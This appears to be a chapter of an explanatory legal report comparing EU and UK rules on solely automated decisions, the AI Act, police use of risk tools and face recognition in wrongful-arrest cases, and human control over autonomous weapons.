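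Article 22D lets ministers decide by regulation whether a particular kind of case counts as having meaningful human involvement. They can also decide which effects are serious enough to count and add detail to the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. In principle, ministers could declare that a quick glance at a screen is meaningful involvement, and the decisions would then no longer be solely automated in law, even though nothing had changed for the claimants.

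British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. They must consider how far a decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A British court could therefore reach a similar result, at least against a lender that follows a credit score almost automatically.

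### The case for each model

A prohibition protects people who never complain. Under the British model, the benefits office can suspend payments without human review as long as it tells claimants and lets them object. If only half of the 350 honest claimants object, the other 175 go without money they were entitled to. They may include the people who are most ill or who struggle to read the language of the letter. In the EU, a legislature would first have to authorise the practice and set safeguards, so there would at least be a public debate before it began.

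The EU's exceptions, however, depend more on the legal relationship between the parties than on the possible harm. A bank may be able to automate loan refusals because the applicant is seeking a contract. A charity that gives out small hardship grants without a contract would need consent or a law that specifically allows it, even if its mistakes did much less damage. A prohibition can also preserve a bad human process. When software is far more accurate than the official, adding the official to the decision can increase total mistakes.

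The British safeguards are also wider in one respect, because all four apply to every solely automated significant decision, including those that a statute authorises. Under the GDPR, the statute that authorises such a decision sets the safeguards.

The British model works reasonably well where people notice a mistake quickly and can go elsewhere in the meantime. Someone refused a loan can often try another lender, but benefits claimants have no such alternative. The European prohibition is the better default for decisions that take away a person's only income.

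### What the EU may change

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that strongly opposes the changes, sets the old and new wording side by side in its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026).

The Commission's text drops the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. Instead, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the exceptions applies. The text also widens the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

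In a 2026 position paper, EDRi describes the change to Article 22 as a move from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The data omnibus*, calls it "minor flexing". Bird & Bird has the better argument about the new opening words. "You may do this only if" and "you may not do this unless" permit the same things, and the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition. Removing the word "right" might still matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

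To use the contract exception, a bank currently has to show why software must decide alone. Under the Commission's text, the fact that an employee could make the decision would no longer count against the bank. Nearly every loan requires a decision about whether the borrower can repay, so the exception could cover almost all of them. Benefits claimants would be no worse off, because they have no contract with the benefits office.

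Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec studied how the proposal might affect workers for the European Trade Union Institute, applying it to past workplace disputes, including the Uber deactivations. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, they concluded that unjust automated decisions could become considerably harder to prove. The institute speaks for unions, and the study is a prediction of how courts would apply a text that may never become law. But drivers have contracts with Uber, and the company could argue that it needs to check for fraud to perform them.

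The Council, where member state governments negotiate, has changed its position on Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the article's structure alone. A later draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), reopened the article but restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. It also appears to have kept the Commission's main change, since its explanatory text would let an organisation automate a contract decision that a human could have taken. Under that text, organisations should also choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but they need not compare those systems with a human decision-maker.

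The governments were due to agree in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an industry association's account. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes its effect on personal data, cookies and security incident reporting. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary from 10 November, covers similar topics. Neither mentions Article 22, but the Council may still have changed it. Anyone who depends on the contract exception should check whether the May wording survived in the mandate itself, Council document ST 14756/26.

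The European Parliament had no position by 10 November, so it had not yet agreed any change to Article 22. For its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled on the GDPR and online privacy. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relaying noyb, reports that most of the centre-right has tended to favour looser rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing ones. EU leaders want to finish the whole simplification programme by the end of 2027, according to Lewis Silkin. The current Article 22 applies until a new version takes effect.

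### The AI Act asks for something else

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build AI systems and how organisations use them, but it has no general rule on whether software may decide alone. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and those that assess whether people are creditworthy.

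A system can satisfy one law and break the other. A supplier could satisfy Article 14 by giving the benefits office software that explains each flag and has a well-designed button for cancelling it. But if nobody at the office looks at the explanations or presses the button, the suspensions are still solely automated, and the office needs an exception under Article 22. In another office, an official might investigate every claim thoroughly but use software whose warnings she can't interpret. Article 22 does not apply because she makes the decisions herself, but the software may fail Article 14.

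The AI Act also covers fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR. A program that only carries out fixed rules written by people generally isn't AI under the Act, so if an office used one to suspend everyone who had moved twice in a year, Article 22 would apply but Article 14 of the Act would not.

High-risk systems do not have to meet these requirements yet. The original deadline for most of them was August 2026, but the EU moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Council proposed these dates in March 2026 (CADE, *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*), and the final law kept them. Parliament approved the changes in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the EU adopted them on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data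 protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

### Three decisions put to the test

The table assumes that software makes each decision with no human involved and uses no sensitive data.

| Question | Benefits suspension | Loan refusal | Film recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision about a person? | Yes | Yes, and the credit score may be one too | Arguably |
| Is it significant? | Yes, it has a legal effect | Yes, it has a similarly serious effect | No |
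| Is it solely automated? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but this no longer matters |
| May software decide alone in the EU? | Only if a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Yes, if necessary for the contract or with explicit consent, and with safeguards | Yes, Article 22 does not apply |
| May software decide alone in the UK? | Yes, with the four safeguards | Yes, with the four safeguards | Yes, Articles 22B and 22C do not apply |

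The benefits column changes if the office pays disability benefits, because the algorithm will then almost certainly use health data. Relying on consent is no more realistic in the UK than in the EU, so a British office would need a basis in law and a substantial public interest, which is close to what an EU office needs. The two models therefore differ most over benefits that depend only on factors such as income and household size.

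Whether EU law lets an algorithm decide the loan alone depends on how strictly a court reads "necessary", and the Commission's proposal would make that test much easier for the bank to meet. If the bank buys its scores from an agency and draws strongly on them, the agency must also qualify for an exception. The agency has no contract with the applicant, but the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so it could argue that the applicant's contract with the bank is enough, though the wording doesn't clearly settle this.

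The film recommendation fails the second question under both models, and no office needs to appoint someone to approve it. If the service inferred a viewer's religion or sexual orientation from what she watched, the general rules on sensitive data could still apply.

### What the legal test leaves out

The test treats all significant decisions the same, however severe their effects. Taking a tenth of a claimant's payment and taking all of it both have a legal effect. Withholding a tenth from each of 350 honest claimants costs them the same in total as stopping 35 payments completely, but many households can get through a month on nine-tenths of their benefit and very few can manage on none. An office could reasonably let software make the small deduction, where the law allows it, and require a human to decide on the full suspension.

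The test also depends on how long the affected person can wait for a correction, regardless of how easily the organisation can undo the decision. A lender can reopen a loan application the next day, but the applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. A benefits office can restore a payment within a week, which is usually soon enough for someone with savings but not for someone whose rent is due tomorrow. Before deciding how much to automate, the office may need to find out how long the person can wait.

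Under Article 22, the number of people affected also doesn't change whether an algorithm may decide alone. An official who misreads a payslip harms one claimant, and her colleagues may well read the next one correctly, but software repeats its mistake in every similar file. Suppose a fault in the payroll records made the algorithm flag 2,000 honest claims in one night, when it usually flags 350 in a month. Article 22 would treat these as 2,000 separate decisions and apply the same tests to each, but the office's phone lines, its reviewers and the local food bank would have to handle all the affected claimants at once.

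The threshold can also exclude harm that is small for each person but large in total. If a shop's software overcharged a million customers by a few pence each, probably none of the overcharges would count as a significant decision, but together they would cost customers tens of thousands of pounds.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to assess the impact of processing that, given its nature and scale, is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This includes extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions. The assessment can identify dangers that the Article 22 test does not cover, but the organisation carries it out itself and can be too optimistic.

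Before switching on the software, an office that passes the legal test should still work out how much a claimant could lose from one wrong decision, how long she could wait for a correction, and how many people the software could affect before anybody noticed. For the benefits office, the answers would justify keeping a human in the loop for full suspensions, even in the UK, where the law might not require one. They would also justify a daily limit on suspensions, so that a fault in the payroll records could not stop 2,000 payments overnight.

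## Using algorithms in policing and criminal justice

Police officers, prosecutors and judges lawfully harm people as part of their work when they arrest, charge and imprison them. Even the arrest of an innocent person can be lawful if the police had good enough grounds at the time. A rule against algorithms that contribute to harm would therefore exclude nearly every algorithm the police might use, including software that compares fingerprints.

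It helps to ask both who authorised the harm and which person judged the individual case. A parliament can authorise the arrest of people who commit bank fraud, but it can't know whether a particular woman has done so. Someone has to examine the evidence about her, and once software has produced her name, everyone involved can easily assume that someone else already has.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the data that police use to fight crime, so the EU and the UK have separate rules for that data. Those rules can also apply to bodies other than the police. If a benefits office has legal powers to prosecute fraud, it may have to follow the ordinary rules when it stops a claimant's payment and the law enforcement rules when it prepares a case against her, even though the same algorithmic flag prompted both.

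### The rules for police, prosecutors and prisons

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), applies to bodies that prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or carry out sentences. Article 11 (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020) requires member states to prohibit, in their own laws, solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decision with appropriate safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention.

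Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exceptions for contracts or consent. Decisions based on sensitive data need suitable protective measures. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, and national law can't authorise it.

The UK used to have a similar prohibition. Since 5 February 2026, sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) have allowed police to make solely automated decisions by default, as the newer British rules do for everyone else. The main restriction concerns sensitive data, including the biometric data used in face recognition. Police may leave a significant decision based on such data to software only if the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision. Unlike the ordinary British rules, section 50B does not require a substantial public interest, although another part of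 the Act requires police use of sensitive data to be strictly necessary.

The police must normally give people the same four safeguards as other organisations, but they may withhold them to avoid obstructing an inquiry or legal procedure, to avoid harming the fight against crime, or to protect public security, national security or the rights of others. If they do, they must reconsider the algorithmic decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

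Suppose a prison's software moves an inmate to a stricter wing because it links him to a smuggling ring. Telling him why would warn the other smugglers, so the prison withholds the reason and an officer reviews the decision. In one way this protects the inmate better than the ordinary rule, under which a human need only intervene if he asks, because an officer must review his case even if he never complains.

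However, the officer hears only the prison's side. If the software confused the inmate with his cousin, the inmate could probably have explained this in a minute, but nobody has asked him. The exemption also removes all four safeguards at once, although a prison may need to hide its reasons for a month and still be able to hear from the inmate. A court might read the word "required" in section 50C narrowly and limit what a prison may withhold, but the section has no express rule for partial exemptions. It also sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify whether the safeguards return once secrecy is no longer needed.

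### A weaker test for the intelligence services

The intelligence services, such as MI5, are subject to their own restrictions on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* narrowed these to "entirely automated" decisions, where the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The restrictions therefore don't apply if a human has that opportunity but doesn't use it.

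If the reviewer at the benefits office approved all 500 flags without opening a file, the suspensions would still be solely automated under the ordinary British test, because her involvement was not meaningful. Under the intelligence test, none of them would be entirely automated, because she could have rejected any of them.

One argument for the weaker test is that it is easier to apply. An inspector can see from a diagram of the process whether someone had the opportunity to intervene, but needs evidence about how she worked to judge whether her involvement was meaningful. However, an agency could pass the weaker test by giving a single employee an override button, and people affected by secret decisions would struggle to find out whether she ever used it.

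### What the AI Act bans and limits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

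A benefits office that treated claimants as likely criminals because they had moved house twice would come close to breaking this ban. Using software to find mismatches between a claimant's declared income and her employer's records would be less likely to break it, because the software would start from a checkable fact about the claim.

Article 5 also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, police may begin without approval, but they must ask for it within 24 hours, and if they don't get it they must stop and delete the results.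 They may never make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

The Act sets looser limits on when police may search recorded images, but it repeats the ban on adverse decisions based solely on the result. This ban is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until December 2027. Another, Article 14(5), prohibits anyone from acting on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police may skip the second person only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

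The table compares how each rule treats a human who approves everything unread.

| Rule | Human involvement it looks for | If the human approves everything unread |
|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Enough that the decision is not solely automated, which Article 11 does not define | Probably still solely automated |
| UK police, sections 50A to 50D | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Still solely automated |
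| UK intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Not entirely automated |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate verification of a biometric match by two competent people | Police may not act on the match, unless a law lifts the two-person requirement |

### Whether police should have looser rules

Secrecy and speed are good reasons for some flexibility. If police tell a suspect that software has linked him to a phone number, he can throw away the phone. When someone has abducted a child, officers may have to follow a lead within minutes, and a false lead may mean only a short roadside stop for an innocent driver.

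Mistakes in criminal justice tend to do more damage than mistakes elsewhere. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes how authorities in North Carolina arrested Jalil Richardson after face recognition linked him to the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, although time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. He said he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

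People also have weaker means of complaint. The directive lets states limit a person's access to her own police data. She can then ask the data protection authority to check the data, but it may be able to tell her little more than that it has done so. Unlike a claimant whose benefit stops, she may not know that the police have made a decision about her.

Criminal suspects have protections that benefits claimants lack, such as a defence lawyer, a judge and a high standard of proof, and defenders of looser rules could point to these. The protections matter, and they eventually freed Richardson, but they often take effect only after an arrest. A suspect in jail also has more trouble collecting the time cards or bank statements that would clear her.

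The need for secrecy justifies telling the person about a decision later, but it doesn't justify making the decision without a human, since an officer can examine evidence in secret. The need for speed justifies short, reversible measures such as stopping a car. Once someone is in a cell, the emergency is usually over, and police have time to check whether they have the right person.

### HART, where officers formally decided

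Software can determine most of a police force's decisions even when an officer is in charge of every one. Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers from the University of Cambridge. Custody officers used it to help decide whether an arrested person could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they followed an agreement for several months. The agreement might require them to accept drug treatment and not to reoffend.

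HART was a random forest, a type of machine learning in which many decision trees each classify a case and the most common answer becomes the result. Its 509 trees were trained on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. They used 34 pieces of information about each person, mostly criminal history but also age, sex and postcode. A high-risk forecast meant that the person was likely to commit a serious offence, such as murder or robbery, within two years. Moderate risk meant only less serious offences, and low risk meant none. Durham intended Checkpoint for people at moderate risk.

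When the developers tested HART on arrests from 2013, about 63 per cent of its forecasts were right. They had designed it to overestimate risk more often than underestimate it, because they considered it worse to miss a future murderer than to treat a shoplifter as dangerous. This choice is defensible, but an officer who doesn't know about it will take a high-risk forecast too seriously.

Formally, the officers made the decisions, so none was solely automated. Whether that was true in practice depends on what they did when they disagreed with HART. Suppose a man with a long record has recently stopped drinking, and his probation officer confirms it. HART has no data on this and classifies him as high risk. If the custody officer can still send him to Checkpoint, and sometimes does so in such cases, she is making the decision. If a high-risk forecast excludes him whatever she thinks, the forecast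 is in effect the decision. The Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

Even a conscientious officer who considered the man's sobriety couldn't work out how much his postcode had contributed to the votes of HART's 509 trees. Critics worried that postcodes could reinforce existing patterns of policing, because people in heavily patrolled areas get arrested more often, and those arrests then make the area look riskier. Only the people who chose the model's inputs could fix that problem. Durham moved to take postcode data out of the model, and later stopped using HART altogether.

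It is unclear whether Article 5 of the AI Act would have banned HART if Durham had been in the EU. Most of the inputs were facts about past offences, but using them to forecast behaviour is still profiling. The exception for tools that support a human assessment covers crimes that someone may already have taken part in, whereas HART was used to predict future ones. Having an officer sign the decision might not exempt such a tool, since the ban depends on what the prediction is based on.

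### Why a face match is only a lead

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold someone has chosen, the software reports a possible match.

Suppose police search for one suspect in a database of 1,000,000 people, using software that wrongly matches 1 innocent person in every 100,000. The database contains 999,999 innocent people, so the expected number of false matches is:

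999,999 × 1/100,000 ≈ 10

If the suspect is in the database and the software finds him, police have about eleven matches, one of which is right. Without further information, each has about a 9 per cent chance of being the suspect. If he isn't in the database, all ten matches are wrong. In both cases the software classifies 99.999 per cent of innocent people correctly, but most of its flags are wrong, as at the benefits office.

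Larger databases produce more false matches. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the Florida system FACESNXT holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos. At the same false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of 40 million different people would produce about 400 false matches. This isn't an estimate of FACESNXT's real performance, because some people appear in both sets of photos and modern software may well have a lower false-match rate.

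The software ranks its candidates, and if the real suspect is in the database, he will often come near the top. This makes the top candidate a better lead than the other ten. But if the suspect is not in the database, someone else still comes top, and that person is likely to look a lot like him. Even a high score does not rule out such a mistake. The software rated Richardson an 85 per cent match, but that figure measured how similar two images were, not the chance that he sold the car.

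Other evidence can turn a lead into a strong case, if it is independent of the person's face. Suppose police learn that a candidate was in the right town on the day of the crime, which would be true of only 1 in 1,000 innocent people in the database. The odds that he is the culprit go from 10 to 1 against to 100 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 99 per cent.

Asking a witness to pick the suspect from a set of photographs helps much less, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. If a witness would always pick the culprit but would also pick a lookalike half the time, an identification improves the odds that the suspect is guilty only from 10 to 1 against to 5 to 1 against. The suspect is still probably innocent, although the police file now contains both a computer match and an eyewitness identification.

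### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity documents to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that a police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through face recognition software. The software returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. It came from Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

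The West Fargo police gave the lead to the Fargo police, who had requested it. Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting, and she was held until Christmas Eve, when she was released after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee. Part of her detention in Tennessee was for unrelated probation violations, so the face match may not account for all of it.

People made every decision in this case. The table shows where one of them could have stopped it.

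| Stage | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Search in West Fargo | An investigator searched for the face on a fake ID | Searching for the face in the bank's surveillance images as well |
| Handover to Fargo | Detectives wrongly assumed that someone had searched the surveillance images | Asking West Fargo which images it had used |
| Investigation in Fargo | A detective sought a warrant | Checking where Lipps was on the days of the crimes |
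| Prosecutor's review | The State's Attorney's Office reviewed the case and it went ahead | Asking what evidence there was besides the match |
| Warrant | The court issued it | Requiring evidence that connected Lipps to North Dakota |
| Jail in Tennessee | Lipps waited more than three months for her transfer | Asking for her bank records at once |
| Jail in North Dakota | Nobody told Fargo police that she had arrived | Notifying the detective on the day of her arrival |

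Much of this comes from the police. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted the mistake about the surveillance images and apologised to the public, though not to Lipps. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that he also said police could have resolved the matter sooner if someone had told them she was in the local jail.

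How much the detective investigated is still in dispute. Lipps is suing him and the city for $10 million and claims that he did not corroborate the lead. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the defendants deny this in their answer and maintain that investigators also used other methods. The city admits that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training. It also argues that any fault "belongs to Lipps or to other parties the city doesn't control". Defendants often raise every available defence, but this one shows how no one may end up being held responsible when one police force runs the search and another makes the arrest. In December 2026 the city asked the judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million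 suit* (2026).

The West Fargo police had the same lead but did not seek charges against Lipps. They told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone for the incident in their city. Their case may have differed from Fargo's, but it shows that officers could treat the match as only a lead.

The software may not have made a mistake. Zibolski pointed out that the photo on a fake ID doesn't have to show the person who carries it. If the fraudster used Lipps's picture, the software correctly identified her, and the police wrongly concluded that she was the woman in the bank. Something similar seems to have happened in Jacksonville, where a sex offender sent an undercover officer photos he had copied from another man's Facebook page. Police searched for the face and arrested the innocent man in the photos, whom a perfectly accurate algorithm would also have identified.

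### What counts as a second check

The AI Act's two-person rule would not necessarily have helped Lipps. Two experts comparing her picture with the fake ID might both have confirmed the match, and they would have been right if the ID carried her photo. Even with an ordinary false match, if one expert is misled by a resemblance, the other may be too, so it is more useful to have one person check a suspect's bank statement than to have two people compare the same faces.

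Photo line-ups, which police rely on, have the same weakness. The other photographs usually show people who resemble the candidate, not the offender, so the candidate may be the only one who closely resembles the man the witness saw. In Richardson's case, the only other investigative step that Reason identifies was a line-up, which police showed to the witness and his brother. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from where he lived. According to *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* by the ACLU of Florida, which represents him, police obtained a warrant with only the match and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up.

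The ACLU also says that police did not tell the judge that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, that Dillon had told them he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, or that a search of number plate records had not found his car nearby. Review by a judge is not much of a check when the judge sees only the evidence against someone.

The same problem arose in Florence, Kentucky, where a man tried to cash a suspect cheque in August 2024. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a Spanish-language account of the later court ruling, explains that software linked the bank's footage to a police photo and to a Facebook profile under another name. A detective concluded that the man was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In his sworn complaint, the detective wrote that he had found the photo using "investigative tools", without saying that this meant face recognition.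 Police arrested Osorio in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May because he had been at work in Nebraska during the cheque incident.

Osorio sued, and in November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. He held that the US Constitution does not let a detective leave it to AI to judge whether there is probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he also denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. This doctrine protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. For this ruling, the judge assumed that Osorio's allegations are true, and Osorio still has to prove them.

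Florence already had a policy that a match was only a lead, so Osorio's case suggests that such a policy is not enough. Officers may also know the rule and break it. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that, according to the complaint, an officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that an arrest based on face recognition needed corroboration and that he had had none. US police have arrested at least 15 people after false matches since 2019, according to the ACLU. Nobody has compared that count with the number of searches, so it does not give an error rate.

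Fargo now has stricter rules. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued the day after Zibolski's apology, treats a search result as an investigative lead and forbids arrests based solely on one. A supervisor must approve each search. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must also check that officers have taken all practical steps and found independent evidence. The report must state that officers used face recognition, which should prevent a vague phrase like the one in Osorio's case. Officers should also submit every available image of the incident, which addresses the mistake that led police to Lipps.

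The policy lists interviews, phone data and bank records as ways to confirm an identity, and these are much better evidence than a second look at the face. However, it doesn't rule out a photo line-up as independent evidence, so a supervisor could approve a case like Richardson's. It also bans Fargo's detectives from using other police forces' face recognition systems, including West Fargo's, although West Fargo's own officers did not seek charges. A more useful addition would be a duty to look for evidence that the candidate is innocent and to show it to the prosecutor and the judge. In Lipps's case, that could have meant checking her bank records before seeking the warrant.

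## Using machines that can apply physical force

People have to exercise control before an armed machine acts, because a death can't be undone, whereas a court can free a suspect whom police wrongly jailed. The argument over these machines is mostly about how early that control should come. An officer could approve each shot, or she could approve a type of target, an area and a time limit and leave the individual shots to the machine.

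### What makes a weapon autonomous

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Turkish broadcaster A News points out that this definition depends on a weapon's function rather than its appearance, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), the weapon's software looks for a target in data from sensors such as cameras, radar or heat detectors.

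A remotely operated machine can have the same motors and explosives as an autonomous one, but a person chooses the target and decides when to fire. In July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated it, killing him. Police made all of these choices. The robot would have been autonomous if they had sent it into the building programmed to explode beside anyone holding a rifle, and it might then have killed one of their own officers.

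The Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to having a human on the loop. Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon might also cover a landmine, which explodes when anyone steps on it. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, avoids this by excluding mines.

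It is hard to tell how widely armies use such weapons. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) quoted Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body that promotes the laws of war, as saying that they were already on the battlefield. Experts cited in the same article say nobody has confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people. Both statements can be true, because a weapon may attack only radars or missiles. Outsiders also can't usually tell from the wreckage whether someone approved the strike.

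### Why police need a reason to shoot this person

Under principles that a United Nations congress adopted in 1990, police may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Even if a suspect has committed serious crimes, police may do so only if he poses an imminent threat to life that nothing less than lethal force can stop.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, argued in *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2016 that a machine cannot judge whether police need to kill someone. Police have a duty to protect the public, and they may take a life only to save one. Whether killing is necessary depends on what that particular person is about to do and what else might stop him. Heyns thought that such judgements need more personal involvement than those soldiers make in combat. He concluded that weapons without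 meaningful human control should have no role in policing, partly because they would violate human dignity.

He did not object to every armed machine. He argued that a machine under human control can extend what a person is able to do, but that the person must then meet a higher standard of responsibility. By that standard, the Dallas police had more to justify than officers caught in a gunfight, because nobody needed to kill Johnson to save the robot. Their chief said the other options would have put officers in grave danger, but critics could still ask whether police might have waited longer.

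AI has improved a great deal since 2016, which weakens the claim that a machine cannot judge. Software can recognise a raised gun, and it doesn't panic, as officers sometimes do when they shoot someone holding a phone. But suppose a man stands in his kitchen with a rifle pointed at the floor while his sister talks to him on the phone. An officer may hold fire because the sister says he is calming down. A machine would have to weigh that too, and testing whether it did so reliably would be very hard, because such scenes are rare and no two are alike.

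The need for speed also justifies automation less in a police robot than in an airbag. A robot has no life to defend, so it can let a suspect shoot at it while a human decides what to do. A fast decision is needed only when the suspect is about to shoot someone else, and even then an officer could usually make it over a video link, as long as the link works. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) similarly concludes that police use of autonomous weapons against people would probably be incompatible with human rights law.

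### What the law of war asks

Soldiers may attack enemy soldiers because of who they are. An enemy soldier eating lunch threatens nobody at that moment, but he is a lawful target until he surrenders or is too badly hurt to fight. This rule makes it easier to describe targets to a machine in advance.

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, limits how armies choose and carry out attacks. Distinction means they may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as rechecking a target or attacking at a different hour.

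Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that a commander can do all this before launch. For example, she might send a weapon to destroy air defence radars in a stretch of empty desert during the next 30 minutes, knowing that the radars are military, that nobody lives nearby and that the weapon recognises their signal. A strike on any of them would be lawful, so it hardly matters which one the weapon finds first. An article in War on the Rocks adds that talk of a "loop" suggests a continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. It proposes emphasising instead the human judgement involved in authorising force before deployment.

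The main objection is that the commander doesn't know whom she is attacking. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users are unlikely to know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. This matters most for proportionality. If the commander sends the weapon over a city for a day, it may find one radar on a hill and another beside a clinic. The military advantage of striking each could be equal, but the civilian harm would be very different, and she can't weigh that harm without knowing where the weapon will strike.

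Gunners who fire artillery don't know exactly whom they will hit either, but they know where the shell should land and roughly when. This makes artillery meaningfully different from the weapon over the city, but much less different from the one in the desert, where the commander has already checked every place the weapon could strike.

Weapons that target people are harder to justify, even in open country. A soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound after the commander has given approval, and the weapon would have to detect this. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including of the rule against "no quarter", which forbids armies to refuse to take prisoners.

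### Limits in place of approval for each shot

If nobody approves each shot, people have to control the weapon through the conditions they set for it. The Red Cross proposed such limits in 2021. They resemble the "boxed autonomy" that Calvert describes, but add a way to switch the weapon off. Each limit leaves some risk, as the invented examples below show.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
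|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only tanks and military radars | The crew of a tank may be trying to surrender |
| Place | A stretch of open sea | A fishing boat may enter after the check |
| Time | 30 minutes | Civilians may arrive within the 30 minutes |
| Scale | No more than two strikes | Both strikes may hit civilians |
| Deactivation | An operator can call off the attack | The enemy may jam the signal |

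The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects can become lawful targets temporarily because of how an army uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers. If someone programs a weapon in the morning to attack the bus, it could kill the passengers in the afternoon. A tank is much less likely to be switched to civilian use.

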